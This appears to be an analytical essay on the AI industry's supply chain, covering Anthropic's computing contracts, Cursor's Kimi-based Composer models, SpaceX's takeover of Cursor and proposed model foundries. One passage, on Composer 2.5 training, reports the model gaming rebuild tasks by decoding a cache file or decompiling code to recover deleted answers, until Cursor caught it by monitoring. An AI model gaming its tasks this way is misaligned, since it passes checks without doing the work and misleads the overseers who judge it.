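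The cloud providers' investments in Anthropic come with conditions tied to computing. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, part of which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their contracts. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion to help Anthropic pay its chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic does not have to pay it in cash as it accrues.

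None of this gives a supplier control of Anthropic. Google and Amazon bought non-voting shares, and their agreements cap their stakes at 14.99% and 12%, although each can waive its own cap. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. The suppliers' stakes slightly reduce the risk of hold-up. If Google did a dollar of damage to Anthropic by raising prices or delaying machines, it would lose at most 15 cents as a shareholder. It would still gain overall if its own business earned more than that as a result.

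### The Colossus contract

Anthropic has the least protection in its contract with SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI had built it in 2024 to train its assistant, Grok. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, with too little demand to use the whole data centre, while Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. xAI had already moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2, where Anthropic soon rented capacity as well.

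Under the terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Over three years that comes to about $45 billion. But the final prospectus allowed notice after the first three months, so Anthropic was sure of only about six months of computing, worth at most $7.5 billion. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reproduces posts in which he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the computing back if supplies became very tight.

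Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the June terms with those Anthropic filed in October. The monthly fee rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After those dates, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, as before.

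The $3.1 billion a month is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of the third quarter, about $3.3 billion. A replacement would normally take 12 to 18 months to arrange, but the contract gives only three months' notice. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic could spend 9 to 15 months short of machines or paying short-term market prices, however high. SpaceX could therefore demand a higher price at almost any time, and Anthropic would have good reason to pay it.

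This is hold-up caused by the GPU shortage, which leaves Anthropic unable to find a second supplier in time. With the printing press, hold-up came from specialized equipment, but GPUs are general-purpose machines, and SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that other customers would easily take up Anthropic's share. If the shortage ended, the same clause would work against SpaceX. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. A glut of GPUs would therefore let either of them threaten to leave and ask for a discount.

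### A landlord's judgment of its tenant's AI

When the deal became public, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and come away impressed, and that SpaceX would rent computing to AI companies taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. In his next post, quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), he added that "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if the AI "engages in actions that harm humanity."

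No published document shows that Anthropic agreed to this. The press release does not mention it, Roytburg could not establish whether it was in the contract, and the prospectus passage that Willison quotes mentions only the 90 days' notice. SpaceX chose not to file the agreements, telling the regulator that they were ordinary business contracts that it did not depend on. So the clause may exist, or Musk may have been describing a right that SpaceX does not have.

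From early 2027 SpaceX can end the agreements for any reason, including disapproval of what Claude does. A harm clause would make a difference only before then, or if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off without waiting 90 days.

Either way, the owner of one AI developer can take away much of another developer's computing because of how the other's AI behaves. Some people worried about AI safety would welcome an outsider with that power, since a developer under commercial pressure may be slow to stop its own product. But Musk is a poor choice to hold it, because he runs a competitor and called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" three months before renting to it. Willison supposes that Musk alone would decide what counts as harm. Nothing on the public record requires him to present evidence, give a warning or allow an appeal, as a government cutting off a developer would normally have to do.

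This power also has practical limits. A compute provider may not be able to see what its customer's models are doing, so SpaceX might have to rely on public reports. It can also shut down only its own machines. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD in several companies' data centres, and uses software to assign work among them. Downing reads the filing as showing that less than a third of the first-half computing bill went on serving customers and most of the rest on research. Anthropic could probably keep Claude running without Colossus by postponing research, but that would slow its next model, which might benefit a competitor.

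### Why Google sells to its rivals

Google's AI chip is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. For years, companies could use the data-centre version only by renting time on it in Google's cloud. Google now also lets other companies own the chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Apple also used TPUs to train the models behind its new Siri.

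Google has several reasons to sell Anthropic access to its best equipment rather than keep it all for itself. The cost of designing a chip is the same however many Google makes, so every TPU that Anthropic uses helps pay for the ones that train Gemini. Long-term commitments to minimum payments make it safer to build more data centres. And if Claude beats Gemini in some market, Google still collects rent from Anthropic and owns part of the company.

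Google owns every layer, but it also buys computing from a rival because it can't always build fast enough to supply itself. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports from SpaceX's filings that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and, from 2027, can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

Both suppliers resemble the integrated chipmakers of the early 1980s, which made other firms' chips when their own did not fill the factory. SpaceX is the closer match because, like Hitachi in the slump that helped Chips and Technologies, it had built more capacity than its own product could use. Its tenants face the same risk as the fabless firms of that time, since they could lose the spare capacity if Grok became popular or SpaceX found a better use for it. For now Musk seems inclined to keep renting it out. Udinmwen reports that he warned SpaceX's engineers that renting out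 the machines might pay better than developing new AI.

Google looks more like Samsung, which makes chips for other companies as well as its own. Google's contract with Anthropic runs for more than seven years, and Anthropic owes it over $100 billion, so Google can hardly treat Anthropic as just a buyer of spare capacity. Early chipmakers often asked for rights in the designs they manufactured. Google and Amazon have instead asked for shares in Anthropic, which give them part of its profits but no claim on Claude's weights.

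The AI industry has no supplier like TSMC, which has vast capacity and no product that competes with its customers'. The most likely candidates are specialist cloud companies such as Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave, which rent out GPUs and have no frontier model of their own to favour. Their weakness is financing. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build, and that its capacity could arrive late or never if they lost that finance. Lambda loses a $34.9 billion commitment if it cannot secure the lease on its building. TSMC, whose largest shareholder is a government, did not have to borrow against its customers' promises in the same way.

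### Developers move closer to the hardware

Cloud companies sell computing to rival AI developers, which are trying to depend on them less. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. Anthropic says the first of these buildings began operating in 2026, and Broadcom's chip leases are the largest part of the plan, at $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its computing spending, cost less in the long run and reduce its dependence on competitors.

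Anthropic will own little of these data centres, although press reports have described it as building its own. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. In a cloud contract, the cloud company chooses when to build, what chips to install and who gets them first. Under Direct, Anthropic reserves the building early and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about what its models need. It also takes on risks that a cloud company used to carry. Some of its power and building arrangements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, and under some of them Anthropic pays the actual cost of fuel.

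OpenAI has gone further and designed a chip, called Jalapeño, with Broadcom. In October 2025, the two companies announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. A developer that designs a chip around its own models can leave out features they do not use and stop paying Nvidia's margin. But a chip that suits one company's models is worth less to everybody else, so OpenAI takes on a more specific investment than a firm that rents standard GPUs. It also needs enormous volume to recover the design cost. A foundry still has to manufacture the chip, so OpenAI has become a fabless firm.

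Meanwhile, OpenAI has been reducing its reliance on a single cloud provider. Microsoft was its exclusive provider until January 2025, then kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025 in a deal that left it with about 27% of OpenAI and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI has also signed large contracts with Oracle and, in November 2025, a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It is a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan. KSL reports that OpenAI expected to share the costs with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

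### Opening or closing

Computing and base-model training are increasingly owned by different companies. Anthropic became a leading developer while owning almost no hardware, and its contracts with the three big clouds run well into the 2030s. Google sells chips and computing time to companies it competes with. Even SpaceX, which built Colossus for its own model, now earns more from renting out computing than from the model.

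Buyers of rented computing are finding it harder to change suppliers. Anthropic wants to replace the short-term deals that made up half of its third-quarter computing bill, and the replacements are contracts of five to twenty years. Most of the conditions that let chip design separate from manufacturing hold reasonably well for rented computing. One large data centre can serve several customers, and machine time is easy to count. Anthropic has shown that a developer can move work between four kinds of chip, although the software to do it took years of investment. Suppliers' incentives are the weak point, because all four of Anthropic's largest suppliers also make AI models.

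Anthropic Direct and Jalapeño seem to be responses to that weakness. They let the developer make decisions about chips and buildings, while others own them and provide much of the financing. The fabless firms that helped pay for new fabs in the 1990s did not become manufacturers. Frontier developers will therefore most likely keep renting most of their hardware under long contracts and design more of it themselves.

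A fall in demand could change this quickly. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, while its minimum payments continue for years. If it could not pay, the companies with the largest claims on it would be Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Google and Amazon already own shares and can waive the caps on their stakes. Debt could then bring computing and model development under one owner, without anyone deciding that they worked better together.

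## Cursor's coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

Anthropic rents its computing but trains its own base models. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, divided the work one layer higher by fine-tuning a base model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already trained and selling the result to programmers under its own name.

Programmers use Cursor to write and review code, often by handing a whole task to an AI agent that reads and changes the files. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, started out selling access to other companies' models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. By March 2026 Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers.

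### A launch that left out the base

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, the open-weight Moonshot model that Composer 2 started from. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model exclusively on code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). That can only have been true of Cursor's own training, because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model.

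A developer who posts as Fynn found the connection within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that records what an application sends over the internet. One request contained the model's identifier, which pointed to Kimi. The Decoder credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, but other accounts begin with Fynn's screenshot.

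Cursor confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". He said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model came from that base, and that Cursor would do full pretraining in future. *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) reproduces the post. Sanger called the failure to name the base "a miss" and promised to name it next time. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a firm that hosts models for other companies, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

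### What each firm supplied

Moonshot supplied the weights of Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them to process each token, a small chunk of text. It is a mixture of experts, meaning much of the model consists of parallel parts and each token passes through only a few of them. This makes a very large model cheaper to run. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing how well it predicted Cursor's own code, how much it knew about programming and how well it kept track of changing information. Cursor also considered how efficiently the model would run.

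Cursor then trained the model in two stages. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict a large mix of text that was mostly code, just as a base model learns from general text. To test whether this helped, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller open-weight model different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. Three runs on a smaller model are modest evidence, but they do test whether continued pretraining improves results after reinforcement learning.

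The second stage was reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model made several attempts at each problem in a simulated Cursor session, with a real code project and the tools that customers' agents use. Cursor ran a copy of its production system for these simulations. Cursor also adjusted the model's behavior, for example by penalizing it for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It penalized long answers too, most heavily on easy tasks, where users notice delay.

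Knowledge of how people use the editor was therefore one of Cursor's main contributions. Cursor picked training problems to match the most common uses and built its main test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. It has not disclosed the training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the later Composer 2.5.

Fireworks ran the model while it practised, and Cursor calculated the changes to its weights. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes, a few gigabytes each time, and Fireworks' clusters in the United States and Europe used them to rebuild the updated model. Tiny numerical differences between the two companies' machines could send a token to different experts within the model, which would make the training signal noisier. Fireworks' software therefore recorded which experts it had used, and Cursor's software used the same ones.

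Moonshot handed over a finished file, and nothing in Cursor's recipe required further work from Moonshot's engineers. That is about as thin as one of Baldwin's crossing points can be, and it resembles the file of shapes that a chip designer sends to a foundry. Cursor and Fireworks, by contrast, had to coordinate at every training step, with the kind of detailed engineering that Monteverde thought would push firms to merge. They did this as separate companies and later used the same arrangement for Composer 2.5.

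### How much of the model was Cursor's

The technical report compares Composer 2 with its base model and with the leading models of the time. The scores are percentages, and Cursor ran nearly all the tests in its own set-up.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
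| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 improved on its base by 25 points on CursorBench, but by much less on the two public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up, which would leave a gain of less than one point. Cursor argues that public tests are a poor guide because they describe each task in unnatural detail and their answers leak into training data. The median CursorBench task has a much shorter description than those in the SWE-bench tests and requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. Cursor's argument is reasonable, but a company that trains a model in its own editor and then tests it on its own engineers' work should expect its largest gain on that test. The CursorBench gain is good evidence that Cursor specialized the model successfully, but weaker evidence that it made the model better at programming in general.

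Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same open Kimi K2.5 weights, and this time Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named them. The fine-tuned model came within a few points of the best proprietary models on an independent coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which scores a model together with its coding tool. Composer 2.5 in Cursor scored 63, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, both at high-effort settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, about a tenth of the $4.14 for Opus 4.7.

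Robinson's "quarter" is harder to interpret. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2.5, Build Fast with AI describes a chart that gives 15% to Moonshot's training and 85% to Cursor's, or nearly six times as much. Neither figure comes with a count of operations, so outsiders cannot check either one. The Decoder reported Robinson's figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity because much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning. The distinction matters legally because, under European rules, the amount of computing a modifier adds helps determine whether it becomes a provider itself.

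A share of computing does not measure a share of ability. Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2, but on its own it scored 36.0 on CursorBench, more than half of Composer 2's score. Hopkins and colleagues' comparison to a blended soup applies here, because nobody can say how well Cursor's training would have worked on a weaker base.

Some behaviour, however, clearly arose in Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. The model sometimes recovered the answer instead. In one case it decoded a leftover cache file to find the deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs), and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor noticed these workarounds with monitoring tools. Moonshot could not have noticed them, because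 it did not run the training in which they developed.

### A licence that protects Moonshot's name

Moonshot released the weights of the first Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with an added condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on its user interface (quoted in Willison, 2026). The condition also covers derivative works.

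Cursor was almost certainly above the revenue threshold. By June 2026 its business revenue was running at about $2.6 billion a year, or roughly $217 million a month, more than ten times the threshold. If Cursor had relied only on Kimi K2.5's public licence, selling Composer 2 without displaying Moonshot's name would have looked like a breach.

Moonshot's statement suggests a different arrangement. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks, and a separate contract can replace the public terms. That contract's terms are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Moonshot waived the attribution requirement beforehand or chose not to enforce it.

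The clause is also vague. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked what counts as a derivative work and how to count users when the licence allows sublicensing. If a company uses Kimi only to clean the data for its own model, does it have to display the name? Reinforcement learning on Kimi's own weights is a much clearer case than training a model only on Kimi's answers, which would raise Duan's question about derivative works.

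Even a clear clause would give users little protection. It exists to advertise Moonshot, which can privately waive it for a customer it wants to keep. Cursor's customers are not parties to the licence, so they cannot insist on the notice.

### Why Cursor wanted its own model

Cursor had a strong financial reason to stop relying on OpenAI and Anthropic. At the prices The Decoder lists for March 2026, a task that sends a million tokens to a model and gets 200,000 back would cost $10.00 on Claude Opus 4.6, $5.50 on GPT-5.4 and $1.00 on Composer 2. Cursor's default was a faster version of Composer 2 that would cost $3.00.

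Cursor's suppliers were also competing for its customers. Anthropic sells Claude Code directly to programmers, and Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200 monthly subscription could use about $5,000 of computing. The estimate comes from a competitor and describes a heavy user. If it is even roughly right, Cursor was paying more for model access than Anthropic charged its own heavy users. Cursor was already losing money on consumer subscriptions and relied on business contracts to support the company.

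This differs from the hold-up in Klein and colleagues' printing example, because Anthropic only had to sell its own product cheaply and did not need to change any agreed price. An open-weight base reduced the problem, since Moonshot could not raise the price of weights that were already public or take them back. Cursor also had an environment, which its suppliers lacked, where a model could practise the exact work that Cursor's customers wanted done.

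Moonshot's weights also limited what Cursor could build. Cursor could train them further but had to accept the size and architecture that Moonshot had chosen, and Composer 2's technical report said there was considerable room to improve on the architecture. Cursor would also have to wait for another developer to release a newer base model and accept its terms. Moonshot changed its licence when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it is free to make its next model expensive or keep it private.

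The Decoder guesses that Cursor kept quiet about Kimi to protect its reputation, because naming the model would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build a frontier model itself. Some customers may also have avoided a Chinese model. Tunguz, an investor, notes that many government agencies restrict Chinese models, but thinks Cursor chose Kimi because it was the best open model available.

Cursor did not pretrain its own model because it lacked enough computing power. It said in April 2026 that this shortage had limited how far it could scale its models. SpaceX, by contrast, had more computing power than Grok could use.

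### SpaceX buys the editor

SpaceX and Cursor began a partnership in April, in which SpaceX provided GPUs and Cursor provided staff, datasets, prompts and software. SpaceX also obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the joint work. It chose to buy Cursor, and *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports a binding agreement on 16 June, days after SpaceX's shares began trading.

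Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX when the deal closed on 14 August 2026. SpaceX issued about 391 million shares at closing, equal to 3% of the shares it already had outstanding, and took over Cursor employees' unvested stock and options. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, calculates that SpaceX paid about 23 times Cursor's annualized business revenue. SpaceX said in its share prospectus that coding gives a model structured information and quick feedback to learn from, and that Cursor could supply such data and bring SpaceX's models to more businesses.

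The companies worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July, and Grok 4.6, released two days before the deal closed. They were also training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times more computing. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

The acquisition brought the four separate layers under one owner. SpaceX now has data centres, a base model, a fine-tuning team and a widely used application, as Google does. Moonshot did nothing to drive Cursor away. The main cause was a shortage of computing. Cursor could train a frontier model only by finding a partner with spare machines, and that partner wanted to buy the company. If GPUs had been easy to rent, Cursor might have pretrained its own model and stayed independent.

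The product stayed open to outside suppliers but nearly lost one of them, OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI doubted SpaceX would respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also adds protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

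Anthropic kept supplying models to the editor throughout. The market-research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic did not want to endanger its access to SpaceX's computing. This is an outsider's inference, but the size of the Colossus contract makes it plausible. Each company would lose something by cutting the other off, since Anthropic uses SpaceX's machines and SpaceX's editor uses Anthropic's models.

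Grok Build also offers models from Google and several open-weight models, so SpaceX sells its rivals' models alongside its own. This is less restrictive than the outcome in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, where a merged firm uses only its own model. Offering rival models makes commercial sense because programmers who want Claude or GPT-6 could easily switch to another editor. SpaceX would have more reason to favour Grok if most programmers came to prefer it.

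### Finding out whose model it is

For the first hours after Composer 2's launch, customers could not learn from Cursor who had made its base model. Fireworks must have known, because it hosted the model, and Moonshot's mention of an authorized partnership suggests that it knew too. The public found out only because Cursor had left a revealing identifier where a programmer could read it.

Testing the model would probably not have revealed its origin. Robinson said Composer 2's evaluation results were very different from Kimi's, and the 25-point gap on CursorBench supports this. The further a modifier trains a model, the less its scores resemble the base model's, so an outside tester would need documents or access to the weights to identify the base.

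Customers and regulators might want to know which model Composer 2 was built on. If researchers had discovered that Kimi K2.5 wrote insecure code in certain situations, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think the warning applied to them, and a regulator looking for affected products would not have had Composer 2 on its list. Further training might have removed the fault, but somebody would have to check. An agency that restricts Chinese models would also want to know the origin if it is concerned about flaws or bias from Moonshot's training, which could survive in Composer 2. If it is concerned that code might be sent to China, hosting matters more than origin, and Cursor used Fireworks' servers rather than Moonshot's.

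Cursor named Kimi when it launched Composer 2.5, so embarrassment improved disclosure. But embarrassment works only on companies that get caught. Regulators could instead ask the hosting firm, which has to know whose weights it is running. That option disappears when a company that modifies an open-weight model runs it on its own machines.

Training a model on another model's answers is even harder to trace, because no one transfers the weights file and no host needs to know. The new protections in OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX concern OpenAI's outputs partly for this reason, since SpaceX trains competing models and its editor constantly handles OpenAI's answers.

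SpaceX's ownership shortens the chain but raises a similar question about data. Autobound (2026) reports that Grok 4.6's model card, the document that describes the model, lists anonymized Cursor workflow data among its training material. If that is right, programmers who once could not tell whose model was in their editor are now helping to train a general-purpose model, and companies that use Grok but not Cursor depend on their work.

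## Which parts of frontier AI could become separate businesses

A shortage of GPUs drove Cursor's sale to SpaceX, so its case does not show whether separate firms could run base training and fine-tuning once GPUs were easier to rent. The conditions drawn from the chip industry are a broader test: a usable interface, little need for the firms to consult each other, scale in one layer, enough customers and a neutral supplier.

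### Four boundaries

Anthropic and many smaller developers already train their models in data centres owned by other companies. Most of the conditions for separating data centres from training are met, but at frontier scale there are few suppliers and few customers, and most of the large suppliers also make AI models.

When a model's weights are open, one company can do the base training and another the fine-tuning. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, tested open-weight models on its own evaluations, picked Alibaba's Qwen and trained it further on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. C3 AI, a business-software company, has been through five generations of this process, starting again as stronger open models appeared. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 150,000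 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. That count measures uploads rather than commercial use, but it shows that outsiders can adapt a model using only its published weights.

A client that tunes a closed model depends much more on the provider than one that tunes an open model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes the usual arrangement, in which the client cleans and uploads its data, and the provider does the training on its own machines and keeps the weights. The client pays once for the training and again each time it uses the tuned model, which it cannot take elsewhere.

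Firms that fine-tune open models depend on developers continuing to release them, and no developer is obliged to do so. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed.

Hosting, which means running a finished model for its users, is already a separate business for open-weight models. The value of Modal, an AI cloud company, more than tripled in five months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*). Two competitors were also raising large sums (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*; Deutscher, 2026, *AI inference provider Baseten reportedly raising $1.5B in funding*). Funding rounds reflect what investors expect, which may not be what hosts earn.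 Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls the market very crowded, which is good for customers who want to switch hosts but bad for the hosts' profits. A host normally holds a copy of the model's weights, so developers of closed models have reason to use only a few hosts they trust.

Applications can also buy access to models through fairly standard APIs. CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, sends about 5–10% of its work to the company's own model and the rest to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones. But an API does not always give an application what it needs. C3 AI's programming system does not appear in public training data. When C3 only looked up the relevant documents and gave them to a model, the model passed 11% of C3's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60%, but each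 response took roughly two minutes. C3 reported these figures to explain why it trains its own models.

| Condition | Data centre and training | Base training and fine-tuning | Model and hosting | Model and application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable interface | Mostly. Machine time is easy to count, but changing chips takes special software | Yes with open weights, little with closed ones | Yes with open weights | Partly. Requests have a common form, but quality varies by model |
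| Little consultation | Partly. Rented GPUs need little, custom chips and buildings need a lot | Yes with open weights | Mostly, though new model designs need work to run fast | Partly. Some tasks require training the model for the application |
| Scale in one layer | Very large in data centres | Very large in base training | Moderate, so many hosts can coexist | Very large in the model |
| Enough customers | Few at the frontier, each of them huge | Thousands, most of them small | Many | Many |
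| Neutral supplier | Rare at the largest scale | Uncertain, since developers can stop releasing weights | Yes for open weights | No. Leading developers sell their own applications |
| Result | Separate owners tied by long contracts | Splits where good open models exist | Already split for open models | Split, with suppliers competing against their customers |

Neutrality is the condition that fails most often, and a proposal from the investment world tries to fix it.

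### A foundry for models

In *Towards Dedicated Model Foundries*, an essay for the investment firm Variant Fund, Fox and Barabander propose a counterpart to TSMC that would train models for clients and sell no applications. They divide model development into three parts. Designing the architecture takes scarce talent, pretraining takes capital, and post-training, their name for the fine-tuning stage, takes access to experts, evaluations and real workflows, which are mostly found inside the companies that use AI.

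Leading developers' contracts prevent them from training on customers' data, so to get expert data they pay experts by the hour through marketplaces such as Mercor and send engineers to work inside customers' offices. Fox and Barabander argue that a company that trained its own model would get the same data free, as a by-product of work it already sells. But such a company cannot afford to train a base model. The foundry would own the base model and the training process, and would license each finished model exclusively to the client whose data shaped it.

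A foundry like this starts with other developers' open-weight base models. Once it has enough clients, it uses their payments to train its own base models, which could beat those of today's leading developers. TSMC similarly used revenue from many chip designers to improve its manufacturing.

Fox and Barabander are investors making the case for foundries, but they also raise doubts about them. They ask how much demand a foundry would need to close a gap of billions of dollars in spending, and whether post-training can ever become as standardized as chip design. They also ask whether most companies need a custom model, since putting a company's documents into a general model's prompt may be good enough. C3's 11% suggests that prompting sometimes isn't enough. The evidence from Thomson Reuters is more mixed, because after two years of work its own model handles only a small share of CoCounsel's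 requests.

Thomson Reuters also shows which costs a foundry could share. The company's final training run used less than $450,000 of computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million that Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, estimated for the whole effort, including people and infrastructure. Unlike in chip manufacturing, where the shared factory was the expensive part, much of the money went on about 30 scientists and engineers and on building the systems around the run. A foundry could spread the cost of those systems across clients, but it would be harder to share the knowledge of more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, which Thomson Reuters already had.

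### What the training firms sell

Fox and Barabander name three companies as early signs of the model foundry: Thinking Machines, Applied Compute and Prime Intellect.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells Tinker, a model-training service launched in October 2025. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an API with four functions. One generates text from the model, another calculates how the weights should change based on the customer's scoring, a third makes the change, and the last saves the result. The customer writes the training loop and keeps control of the data, while Tinker manages the GPUs.

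Thinking Machines' Tinker is the closest thing in AI to Mead and Conway's design rules, which let an engineer design a chip without knowing the details of the factory that would make it. Thinking Machines moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice without downtime, so its customers did not have to care which machines they were using. One customer, the forecasting company Mantic, has used Tinker since its launch, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*.

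Applied Compute, founded by three former OpenAI researchers, adapts open models for its clients. In September, Nieva's *Tre ex ricercatori di OpenAI vogliono rendere l’IA più economica* (2026) reported that the company was seeking $350 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, and Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round* confirms that it raised the money. Prime Intellect sells a broader range of services, including computing power, reinforcement learning, simulated environments for agents to practise in, and hosting. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that it has over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualized revenue.

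That revenue is large for a young company, but it would pay for only about one day of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. It averages about $17,000 a year per customer. Firms like this may therefore not be able to pay for frontier base models.

Training firms currently mostly avoid the expense of developing base models by using ones that other companies have paid for and published. Tinker, for example, began with 14 Qwen and Llama models and has since added more than 20, from families including Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's open-weight models. Several of these families come from Chinese developers. The chip foundry, by contrast, owned the stage that nobody else could afford.

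Thinking Machines began to change this in July, when it released Inkling, its own open-weight base model. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available and recommended it as a base for customizing. This follows the path Fox and Barabander laid out, except that Thinking Machines gives the weights away and charges for services around them.

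The firms' neutrality is also less complete than the essay suggests. Thinking Machines clearly promises never to train on customers' content, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Prime Intellect has moved into applications. Its coding agent, launched in August, has had more than 300,000 downloads, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026). A start-up that builds coding agents and buys training from Prime Intellect would now be buying from a competitor, which is roughly the position Cursor was in with Anthropic. None of the three training firms appears to have made a pledge like TSMC's to have no products of its own.

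### What holds the layers together

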